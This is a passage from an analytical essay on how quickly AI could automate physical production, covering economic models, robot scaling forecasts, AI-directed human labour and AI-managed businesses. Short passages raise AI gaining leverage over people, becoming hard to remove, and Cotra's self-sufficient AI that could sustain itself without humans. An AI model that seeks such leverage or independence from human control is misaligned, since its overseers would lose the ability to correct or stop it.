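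Companies say little about how often their cars need this help. Senator Ed Markey complained to the federal road-safety regulator that seven of them had refused to tell him. Waymo's filings in California provide some data, listing 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides by Hubbard's calculation. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, so by this measure the cars were not becoming more independent.

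Robotaxis also need people for physical work that advice can't replace, such as changing a tyre or cleaning a seat. Waymo has a specially trained team in the United States that responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviews a depot worker about what passengers leave behind. Some of the work falls to people outside the taxi companies. A human driver would wake a passenger who had dozed off, but in a case described in The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026), Los Angeles firefighters opened the door of a robotaxi to ask one if he was all right.

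These tasks need people in the same city, but not in every car, because a car can usually drive to a depot or wait for help. But a mine can't be moved, and Lee gives the example of one in Chile, where someone has to be on site to do whatever the machines can't. He adds that work of this kind, including cable repair, is too scattered for a small group of people in one place to do.

Binder thinks the remaining tasks would be a limited obstacle. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes that employers can divide up labour and move it wherever they need it, which is a fair approximation for large factories but a poor one for the pumping station, where one attendant has to wait for five minutes of work. Companies could reduce the problem by redesigning the site,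 for example by adding a spare pump so that repairs could wait for a technician who visits 20 stations in turn.

### Machines that did spread quickly

Forethought points out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years for a time. These examples show that factories can expand quickly when people want the product. But they are successes picked in hindsight, and a list of promising machines made in 2020 might well have included Starship's robots.

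Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars were easier to adopt than many robots are. A solar panel has no moving parts and needs little attention. A smartphone works as soon as its owner switches it on, and anyone who drives a petrol car can drive an electric one on the same roads. But engineers often have to rearrange a production line around an industrial robot. Companies want to build humanoid robots partly because one that could take a worker's place would avoid much of this rearrangement, but it would also need to be durable.

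Even growth this fast takes a long time to produce very large numbers of robots. Suppose that manufacturers make 50,000 useful humanoids in the first year, roughly the rate at which they shipped humanoids of any kind in 2026. If annual output doubled every year, they would have made 100 million after 11 years. If it doubled every two years, they would need about 19 years. Both figures ignore robots that wear out. They fall within Lee's estimate that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with human-level abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots.

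Manufacturers could beat this schedule by starting from a higher level of production. Car companies already make many of the parts, and Forethought expects owners of existing factories to switch to making robots if robots became valuable enough. Output might then grow more than tenfold in a few years before anyone had to build many new plants. The calculation above also assumes that buyers want 100 million humanoids, but a smaller number of specialised machines might do much of the same work.

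Binder argues that delays of this kind are minor, because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years of adoption are "a rounding error" next to that uncertainty. That is a reasonable view when forecasting when physical production will be fully automated. But during those years AI could already be doing most of the cognitive work while people still controlled much of what it needed from the physical world, and a few years would be long enough for either side to use its leverage.

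## Economic growth when only cognitive work is automated

If AI could do all cognitive work while physical production still needed people, companies could have as much accounting, software and engineering design as they wanted, but no more electricians, cranes or copper than before. Output would still rise, though estimates of the increase range from a doubling to more than tenfold.

Most of the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, however plentiful the other becomes. If it is above 1, adding more of the plentiful input can keep raising output. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* gives a historical example of each. Machines made farming far more productive, and agriculture shrank to 1% or 2% of American GDP. Powered looms made cloth cheaper,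 but textiles became a larger part of Britain's economy.

### A two-sector illustration

Imagine an economy with a physical sector that produces P and an intelligence sector that produces I. Both start at 1 and have equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output Y is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/P + 0.5/I)

If P stays at 1 and I rises from 1 to 10, output rises from 1 to 1.82, and it cannot exceed 2 however large I becomes. With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes Y = (0.5√P + 0.5√I)², and output can grow without limit as I rises. The table assumes that each sector is paid according to what an extra unit of its product adds to total output.

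| Intelligence output | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Physical share of income | Total output, elasticity 2 | Physical share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 4.33 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30.25 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 2 at most | almost 100% | no limit | almost 0% |

The physical sector's income rises in both cases. When I reaches 10, it more than triples with an elasticity of 0.5 and roughly doubles with an elasticity of 2, although in the second case the sector's share of total income halves. The intelligence sector's income differs much more between the two cases. With an elasticity of 0.5, the sector produces ten times as much but earns about a third of what it did before, because the price of its output has fallen so far.

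The ceiling on output depends on the physical sector's starting share of income. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can grow at most by a factor of one divided by that share. If the share were a third instead of a half, unlimited intelligence would triple output instead of doubling it.

### Kording and Marinescu's model

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, add workers and machines to this picture. Their intelligence sector covers everything that people could do virtually. Their physical sector covers whatever requires a body on the spot, including surgery and classroom teaching, so it is much broader than making and repairing things. The model has three equations:

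- Total output: Y = [τP<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − τ)I<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>
- Physical sector: P = [α<sub>P</sub>K<sub>P</sub><sup>ρ<sub>P</sub></sup> + (1 − α<sub>P</sub>)L<sub>P</sub><sup>ρ<sub>P</sub></sup>]<sup>1/ρ<sub>P</sub></sup>
- Intelligence sector: I = [α<sub>I</sub><sup>1−ρ<sub>I</sub></sup>K<sub>I</sub><sup>ρ<sub>I</sub></sup> + (1 − α<sub>I</sub>)<sup>1−ρ<sub>I</sub></sup>L<sub>I</sub><sup>ρ<sub>I</sub></sup>]<sup>θ<sub>I</sub>/ρ<sub>I</sub></sup>

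Each ρ sets an elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | All workers | 1 | Choice of units |
| β | Share of workers in the physical sector, so L<sub>P</sub> = βL and L<sub>I</sub> = (1 − β)L | Varies | Workers move until both sectors pay the same wage |
| K<sub>P</sub> | Physical capital, such as machines and buildings | 1.38 | 4.6 units for each physical worker, with 30% of workers in physical jobs |
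| K<sub>I</sub> | AI capital (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) | 9 | Chosen so that AI is abundant |
| α<sub>I</sub> | Share of intelligence tasks that AI does | 0 to 1 | Raised step by step |
| α<sub>P</sub> | Weight of capital in the physical sector | 0.70 | Chosen to illustrate a rise and fall in wages |
| τ | Weight of the physical sector in total output | 0.20 | Chosen for the same purpose |
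| ρ | Substitution between the two sectors | −0.67 (elasticity 0.6) | Capital and labour in American manufacturing |
| ρ<sub>P</sub> | Substitution between physical capital and workers | −0.67 (elasticity 0.6) | Capital and labour in American manufacturing |
| ρ<sub>I</sub> | Substitution between intelligence tasks | 0.55 (elasticity 2.2) | Substitution between similar goods |
| θ<sub>I</sub> | Returns to scale in intelligence; below 1, doubling the inputs less than doubles the output | 0.94 | Professional services |

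In the baseline simulation, both kinds of capital stay fixed while AI takes over more and more intelligence tasks. This affects wages in two opposing ways. Cheaper intelligence makes physical workers more productive, which raises their pay. But people who lose intelligence work move into physical jobs, where they have to share a fixed stock of machines, which lowers it. Solving the equations at the baseline values gives roughly these results:

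| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in the physical sector | Wage (start = 100) | Total output (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 60% | 134 | 390 |
| 50% | 71% | 131 | 460 |
| 90% | 92% | 116 | 560 |
| All | 100% | 107 | 580 |

In Kording and Marinescu's simulation, the wage rises by about a third, then loses most of the gain while output keeps growing. The jump in output is not a forecast, because the simulation starts with a large stock of unused AI. The wage path is not a forecast either, because they chose two of the parameter values to produce this rise and fall. With the physical sector's weight at 0.35 instead of 0.20, the wage never falls.

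Wages also don't fall if the stock of AI grows fast enough. In another set of simulations, AI takes five years to automate all intelligence tasks. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, they rise more slowly but still don't fall. Wages do fall when Kording and Marinescu combine the slower growth with an elasticity of 1.33 between the sectors, but they then recover and can grow without limit.

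They conclude that their findings contradict the idea of a "singularity", in which growth explodes as machines become more intelligent. With an elasticity below 1 and a fixed physical sector, their model rules out unlimited growth. But at their baseline values, output can still rise to about 18 times its level before automation, even with no additional machines or buildings. Their argument is therefore much stronger against infinite growth than against growth large enough to transform an economy.

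### Evidence on the elasticity

No one has directly measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work across the economy. Kording and Marinescu take their value from manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour an intelligence input. The analogy is loose, since a welder does physical work but counts as labour.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. The figure comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and the paper acknowledges that some other estimates are below 1 and some are above it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an even lower value and describes production as a chain with weak links, in which the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the rest.

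Epoch AI thinks the true elasticity is probably well above 1, partly because of evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall came from people leaving work altogether. Fitting the production function to the data gives an elasticity of 12.9, but Epoch AI warns against taking this figure seriously.

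The pandemic is weak evidence for a high elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. Accountants working from home showed that accounting doesn't need an office, but not that it can replace bricklaying. The jobs that moved home were also the easiest to move. Epoch AI concedes that the small fall in GDP might only show that people can do a large share of tasks remotely.

Its other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily workers with and without a college education can replace each other. Most fall between 1 and 3, and correcting for selective publication suggests a value closer to 4. But education is a poor guide to which jobs are physical, since surgeons need a lot of it and many office clerks need little.

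A constant elasticity far above 1 is also implausible. At an elasticity of 10, with a hundred times as much remote work, Epoch AI's formula implies that an economy could stop all physical work and lose only about 4% of its output, when in reality everyone would run out of food. The elasticity must therefore fall as physical production becomes scarcer, even if it is high for moderate changes, such as replacing business flights with video calls. It is probably also lower over a few months than over ten years, because companies need time to redesign products and buildings to use less physical work.

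### Estimates for automating remote work

Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Few jobs consist only of such tasks. All five of the most important tasks could be done remotely in just 13% of occupations.

Epoch AI then estimated what would happen if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and half of the displaced people moved into non-remote work. GDP would roughly double with an elasticity of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Spread over a decade, that means annual growth of about 7% and more than 25%, respectively. Epoch AI considers the higher estimate more likely, but the evidence on the elasticity supports an estimate much closer to the lower one.

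Much of the growth in the lower estimate comes from remote workers moving into non-remote jobs. If 66% of work is non-remote and nobody switches, the ceiling on output is 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its current level. If half of the remote workers switch, the non-remote workforce grows by about a quarter, and the ceiling rises to 1.9 times current output.

Korinek and colleagues estimate how much of this could happen by 2030. They leave out advances in robotics and attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and annual growth reaches 15%. In the most modest, GDP is only 1.6% higher. Both use the same elasticity, so the difference comes from assumptions about how quickly AI improves and spreads and how much it disrupts workers.

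Estimates from a single model can vary just as widely over longer periods. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a result from Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040. Growth reaches 13% a year by then in their fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks AI will be general enough to remove the weak links sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, replies in effect that growth can't accelerate until machines take over the vast majority of those links.

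### Who gains when physical work is scarce

A larger income share for the physical sector suggests that the people who control it have more leverage. In the two-sector illustration, with an elasticity of 0.5 and I at 10, losing a tenth of physical output lowers total output by about 9%, while losing a tenth of intelligence output lowers it by 1%.

Income shares only measure the effect of small losses, however, so AI can be cheap and still be hard for the economy to give up. If all the AI disappeared and I fell from 10 back to 1, total output would drop by 45%, even though the intelligence sector had been earning only 9% of income.

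Manual workers would have to share the physical sector's gains with the owners of land, energy and factories. The owners are in a stronger position because an unemployed accountant can learn to hang plasterboard and compete with manual workers, but can't compete with the owner of a copper deposit or a grid connection. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, workers receive about 62% of the physical sector's income before automation and 35% once all intelligence tasks are automated. The rest goes to the owners of physical capital.

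Factory owners would lose some of this advantage as competitors built new plants, but building them takes time. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an opinion article by Körding and Marinescu, reports that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average. Owners of good land or mineral deposits could keep their advantage for longer.

How much manual workers gain depends heavily on how easily cognitive workers can move into manual jobs. Kording and Marinescu assume that people change sectors freely, so everyone earns the same wage. Korinek and colleagues assume that switching is slow and difficult. In their extreme scenario, wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in all other occupations than they would have been without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

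The average wage in that scenario is only about 10% higher, which suggests that manual workers would lose much of their 34% gain if office workers could switch easily. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers, so if a fifth of them moved, the other occupations would have a third more workers. Electricians would have some protection because newcomers need years of training and often a licence, but warehouse workers would have very little.

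Owners of capital could gain much more than workers even while wages rise. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group are better paid than they would be without AI, but labour's share of American income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030.

### If one task in 20 still needs people

Binder's argument about the one task in 20 that still needs people is also a reply to the bottleneck in these models. Suppose 100 people are split evenly across 20 tasks, with five on each. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 people can work on the last one, and total output can grow 20-fold. Binder expects that someone would probably have automated the last task by then.

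The reply works even if the tasks cannot replace each other at all. But it assumes that machines can do 20 times as much of the other 19 tasks, and that the 100 people have the skills and tools for the remaining one. It also assumes that robots already do most physical work, which Binder expects of any AI that can do every cognitive job. If AI does only cognitive work, far more than one task in 20 is left for people, and the same arithmetic gives a much smaller increase in output.

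| Work that still needs people | Share of all work | Most that output can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Epoch AI classifies as non-remote | 66% | 1.5 times |
| Jobs outside Korinek and colleagues' cognitive occupations | 38% | 2.7 times |
| Kording and Marinescu's estimate of physical jobs | 30% | 3.3 times |
| One task in 20 (Binder) | 5% | 20 times |

Even these smaller gains would require far more physical capital. If all of America's office workers took up manual jobs, they would need vehicles, tools and building sites. Binder expects investors to bid up machinery prices and construction wages in the early years of an industrial boom, and people to move into factory work while the boom lasts. The boom would help manual workers at first, because demand for their labour could grow faster than office workers could retrain.

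For the later stage, when robots do most of the work, Kording and Marinescu suggest relabelling the two sectors as the tasks machines can do and the tasks that still need people. The mathematics stays the same, and the human tasks remain the bottleneck. But if these tasks are only 5% of the economy, the ceiling they impose is so high that it may hardly matter, and if full automation of production removes them entirely, there is no human bottleneck.

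### Better designs and the limits of intelligence

The model also leaves out that AI could make existing workers and machines more productive before it had any robots. An AI system could design a part that needs fewer welds, schedule deliveries so that crews don't stand idle, or find the cause of a recurring fault. Kording and Marinescu's equations allow for higher physical productivity, but their simulations hold it fixed. If AI raised physical productivity by half in the two-sector illustration, with an elasticity of 0.5 and I at 10, output would be 2.61 instead of 1.82, and the ceiling would be 3 instead of 2. A tenfold gain from AI-directed human labour, which Forethought considers possible, would raise the ceiling tenfold.

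How large such improvements could be depends partly on whether there is a limit to what intelligence can achieve with a given set of tools. Kording's example in Penn Today is restacking books on a table. A smarter person might do it faster, but moving each book by hand takes a minimum time. This is convincing for one person with a fixed task, but less so for a warehouse, where an intelligent manager might discover that most of the books don't need to be moved.

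Some people believe that intelligence has diminishing returns even without physical bottlenecks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, since each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. The economics writer Noah Smith, who discusses this view on Noahpinion, thinks humans may already be close to the limit at some kinds of judgement, because data contain limited information and small errors make chaotic systems unpredictable.

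He still thinks AI could bring huge productivity gains, for three reasons. People can build more computers and robots to run more copies of an AI, but they can't manufacture more people. AI may also find patterns in nature that are too complicated for any person to understand but regular enough to exploit. Finally, AI could gather the tacit knowledge scattered among a company's employees. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. He argues that rivals can't steal the method because no employee knows all of it. Sensors and cameras throughout a factory could let AI learn many such tricks and test improvements quickly.

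The tacit-knowledge argument is the most relevant to an economy that is short of robots because, if it is right, AI would raise output from existing factories. But the AI would still have to test its ideas on real equipment, and greater intelligence doesn't shorten physical steps such as heating a furnace. Korinek and colleagues find that physical tasks also hold back research. In their extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of useful ideas by 2030, although they consider this a lower bound because the model omits some of the ways AI progress could speed up further AI progress.

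Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that more intelligence brings diminishing returns. The highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than people just below them. The number of researchers keeps growing while each one contributes less to economic growth. Computers and the internet added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth at their peak, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. But the earnings data cover only the narrow range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about machines far outside it. The chatbot study measured early tools in workplaces that had barely reorganised around them, so the small effect could as easily come from slow adoption as from a limit on what intelligence can do.

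## People working under AI direction in place of robots

A company with capable AI but no robots can have the AI direct people to do physical work. Suppose a worker has to replace a part in an unfamiliar boiler. She points her phone's camera at it, and the AI identifies the model, looks up the procedure and tells her which valve to close first. After she closes it, the AI checks the pressure gauge through the camera. If the pressure is falling, the AI gives her the next step, and if it isn't, the AI looks for the reason and changes the plan. A robot works through much the same loop, using motors instead of a worker.

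According to Forethought, AI could also search the recordings for ways to improve a whole factory, and use them to coordinate many people on a complicated project by following everyone's progress and adjusting the plan as they work.

### What instructions can replace

AI direction replaces the knowledge of what to do next, so a worker no longer has to remember a procedure, read a drawing or diagnose a fault. The worker still needs strength, a steady hand and a feel for how tight a bolt is, just as a driver with a navigation app still has to know how to drive. Speech is also too slow to correct a movement already under way. By the time the worker hears "stop", the drill may have gone through the pipe. AI direction should therefore help most in jobs where each step is easy but choosing the right one is hard, such as finding an electrical fault, and least in jobs like plastering, where most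 of the skill is in the movement.

The AI may also lack the knowledge its workers need. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a problem on a particular machine. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI on this tacit knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could rediscover much of it by trial and error. Her first answer depends on companies recording skilled workers while they still employ them.

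### The tenfold estimate

In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. In a forum version of the note, Forethought adds that this could happen within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to get 12, then round down. The last column gives the result for more cautious values. The values are illustrative, not measured.

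| Factor | Forethought's estimate | Basis for the estimate | More cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | Pay gaps, and differences in output within firms | 1.3 times |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Differences in productivity between firms | 1.5 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | A guess at how many cognitive workers would switch | 1.5 times |
| Combined | about 10 times | | about 3 times |

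Part of the evidence for the first factor is that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. The best-paid earn twice as much as the lowest-paid, but only a third more than the average labourer if the average is $19.50. Pay can also differ because of living costs, unions or night shifts, and AI could not turn those differences into higher output.

Forethought's other evidence on workers is better because it measures output directly. Two studies of variation within firms imply that a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is that good, and AI would have to raise the average worker to that level to achieve the full gain. Some of the best workers' lead must come from strength, dexterity and practice. If half of that lead comes from knowledge that AI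 could supply, the gain falls to between 1.3 and 1.45 times. Forethought points out that AI might instead find better methods than any worker uses today, which would make the gain larger.

The second factor is the largest and probably the least well supported. Forethought compares average firms with firms two standard deviations above them, which are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. It uses two standard deviations rather than three because AI could not quickly improve a firm's equipment. But even these firms may owe much of their lead to better machines, a better location or products that sell for more. The best sawmill's methods may do little for a mill with old saws. And if the best firms also hire the best workers, the first two factors partly count the same advantage twice.

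Doubling the number of manual workers is possible but would take a huge shift in employment. If physical production employs a third of the workforce, another third would have to join it, or nearly everyone who could do their current job from home by Dingel and Neiman's estimate. The amount of equipment they work with would also have to double.

Machines limit the other two factors as well. If a paper machine already runs at full speed, its operator can't double its output, however good the instructions are. A threefold rise therefore seems easier to defend than a tenfold one. It would still be enormous, and much of it would not require instructing workers through earpieces, since an AI could improve a factory's schedules and layout while its workers did each task as before.

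### A randomised trial with novices

The best experimental evidence on AI guidance for manual work comes from a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked on five tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks.

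Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of the five differences was statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of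 the 22 steps tracked.

The estimate of 1.4 is close to the cautious value for workers in the table, but the similarity means little because the trial measured how often novices succeeded, while Forethought's factor concerns how much experienced workers produce.

The trial also tested advice on request, which is much weaker than direction. Participants decided when to ask for help and what to show the AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. An AI that watched through a head-mounted camera could point out mistakes that a novice would not know to ask about. More capable models might also do better than those of mid-2025. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues checked, participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed, so more contact with the AI may not be enough.

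Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests that novices learn manual skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions. An AI that could play the right clip at the right moment, or use smart glasses to mark the spot to touch, might therefore teach more than one that only gives verbal instructions. Novices may also be unable to recognise a bad instruction that an experienced plumber would ignore. This matters more when the AI gives orders than when it gives advice.

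### Businesses with AI managers

Andon Labs is testing AI agents as managers at a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents decide what the staff should do but mostly leave them to work out how. At the shop, an agent called Luna handles stock, prices and suppliers while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). At the café, an agent called Mona manages almost everything except making and serving the coffee.

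Both agents found workers without a special service. Like Luna, Mona posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). But the agents still depend on people at Andon Labs for things they can't get themselves. The company is the staff's legal employer. It also opened Luna's bank account and still approves significant purchases, according to NBC News. Without a cooperative company, it would be harder for an AI to hire and manage people.

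The agents' instructions depend on how well they understand the workplace, and Mona understood the café poorly. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. One employee quoted in ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* thought Mona would have had a very hard time without someone there to fix things. The staff did much of the perceiving and some of the planning, as well as the physical work.

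Luna's problems have more to do with memory and judgement. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," a worker says in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna excused 27 late arrivals and approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. The dismissal that made headlines in August was partly a human decision. Andon Labs asked Luna whether the worker was still a good fit, and people at the lab reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026).

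Both businesses have lost money, though it is hard to tell how much of the loss the AI caused. NDTV reports that Luna's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. Entrepreneur says the shop is down $62,000, but that figure may be the money left rather than the money lost. The shop's rent of $7,500 a month would explain nearly all of the decline NDTV reports, if Luna pays it from that account. The café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 while Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ynet. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental* (2026) notes that much of the early spending went on one-time set-up costs.

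Andon Labs later switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back the excessive orders. The change shows that a better model can improve a workplace without new equipment or retrained staff, which is an advantage of AI direction over robots. So far, these experiments don't support the idea that AI management would triple output. They don't refute it either, because they involve two small businesses with no human-run equivalents for comparison, and today's agents are much weaker managers than the AI that Forethought has in mind.

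### Whether people would accept it

Cotra asked Lee about a world in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces did unskilled physical work for an AI population. Lee agreed that an AI could one day run a whole society this way, telling a group of people exactly what to do, though he thinks it would take far more than the thousand people she suggested. He expects this to be a "theoretical possibility" at least a decade before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

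Lee was talking about a whole society under AI control, and people might accept much more control in a paid job. Many delivery drivers already follow routes that software chooses, and many warehouse workers take instructions from a computer through a headset. But these systems direct only part of the work, and people might object far more to an AI that watched every movement, especially if their employer used the recordings against them.

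ynet describes a system at the Stockholm café that measures how long a barista takes to make a coffee, how many unnecessary movements they make and how long customers wait. It then reports which workers are efficient. The system monitors baristas but doesn't guide them as they work, and ynet calls it one of the more controversial parts of the experiment. Forethought acknowledges that workers might lose some freedom in exchange for higher productivity, and that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect how fast AI direction spreads.

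Workers' ability to refuse would depend on how easily an employer could replace them. A shortage of manual workers would help them, but AI direction could weaken their position by making them more interchangeable, which Forethought thinks might also reduce differences in pay. An electrician has less bargaining power if a former accountant, following AI instructions through an earpiece, can do most of the same work after a month's training. Licensing rules and the risk of electrocution for inexperienced workers would slow this down.

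The arrangement could also help robots replace these workers, because cameras on the workers would record large amounts of skilled movement. If 440,000 people each wore one for 2,000 hours a year, they would record about 100,000 years of video annually, as much as Goldberg's data gap. Going by Generalist's results, such recordings could help train robots, though ordinary video might be less useful than data from the devices that Generalist has people wear. Workers who expect the recordings to train their replacements would have another reason to refuse the cameras or ask for a much higher wage.

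## How long physical production would lag behind superhuman AI

Before it had many robots, a superhuman AI could raise physical output by directing people, perhaps tenfold by Forethought's estimate, but it would still need those people. Forecasts of how long it would need them range from a few years to forever, partly because forecasters have different end points in mind.

### Cotra's six milestones

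Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, defines three thresholds by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working.

| Threshold | What happens if the people are removed |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls by less than 100% for the first time, because the machines can just about keep going alone |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AI were removed instead |
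| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were only getting in the way |

AI is past supremacy in chess, where a person paired with a chess program can at best agree with all its moves, but it has not even reached adequacy in farming.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip plants, the factories that equip them, and power stations. Writing in 2026, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been very surprised to learn that it already had. Companies could easily fail to notice when this happened, because none would hand their research to AI agents that could only barely do it. She thought parity could follow a couple of years later. The field would then have millions of AI researchers instead of thousands of human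 ones, so she expected supremacy within another year, by about 2031.

Production would come later. Cotra expects the AI systems that emerge from this process to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip plants, from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks the remaining work would then mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough actuators for it to use.

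Production adequacy is close to what she calls self-sufficient AI, AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if all humans were gone. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that this might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Her forecasts suggest a lag of about five years at most between AI that does research better without people and AI that could survive without them. She also saw some chance of almost no lag. For 2026, she put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research at 10% and the chance of self-sufficient AI at 2.5%, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

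AI could become deeply integrated into physical production well before any of the production milestones. A power grid, for example, could depend heavily on AI and still need repair crews. AI could therefore become hard to remove much sooner than people become unnecessary.

### Why the arrival date matters

The number of robots in the world when superhuman AI arrives depends heavily on the year. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026. The table shows how many robots there would be if humanoid shipments doubled or tripled every year after that and the stock of industrial robots kept growing by 9% a year. The totals assume that no humanoid wears out.

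| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped that year, doubling | 50,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million |
| Humanoids shipped that year, tripling | 50,000 | 450,000 | 4 million | 36 million |
| Total shipped since the start of 2026, doubling | 50,000 | 350,000 | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |
| Total shipped since the start of 2026, tripling | 50,000 | 650,000 | 6 million | 55 million |
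| Industrial robots in operation | 5.5 million | 6.5 million | 7.7 million | 9 million |

Manufacturing employs roughly half a billion people worldwide. If superhuman AI arrived in 2028, there would be one humanoid robot for every 800 to 1,400 of them, almost certainly too few to run physical production even if every robot worked perfectly. By 2032 there would be one for every 80 workers if shipments had doubled each year, or one for every nine if they had tripled. In the tripling case, the roughly 55 million robots could in principle do the work of a third of the world's manufacturing workers by running three shifts. So there might be enough humanoids to run physical production if superhuman AI arrived in 2032.

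Humanoid shipments roughly tripled in 2026, going by Counterpoint's count of 16,000 for 2025. Morgan Stanley expects slower growth after that. It forecasts that China could ship as many as 446,000 humanoids in 2030, up from about 50,000 in 2026, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030* (2026), which works out to growth of 73% a year. But the bank has been raising its forecasts quickly. In January it expected China to ship only 14,000 in 2026.

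In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. Continuing that trend would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They don't trust this projection because the trend starts from a tiny base and most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing. Production of robot arms, which factories have bought for decades, takes about eight years to double.

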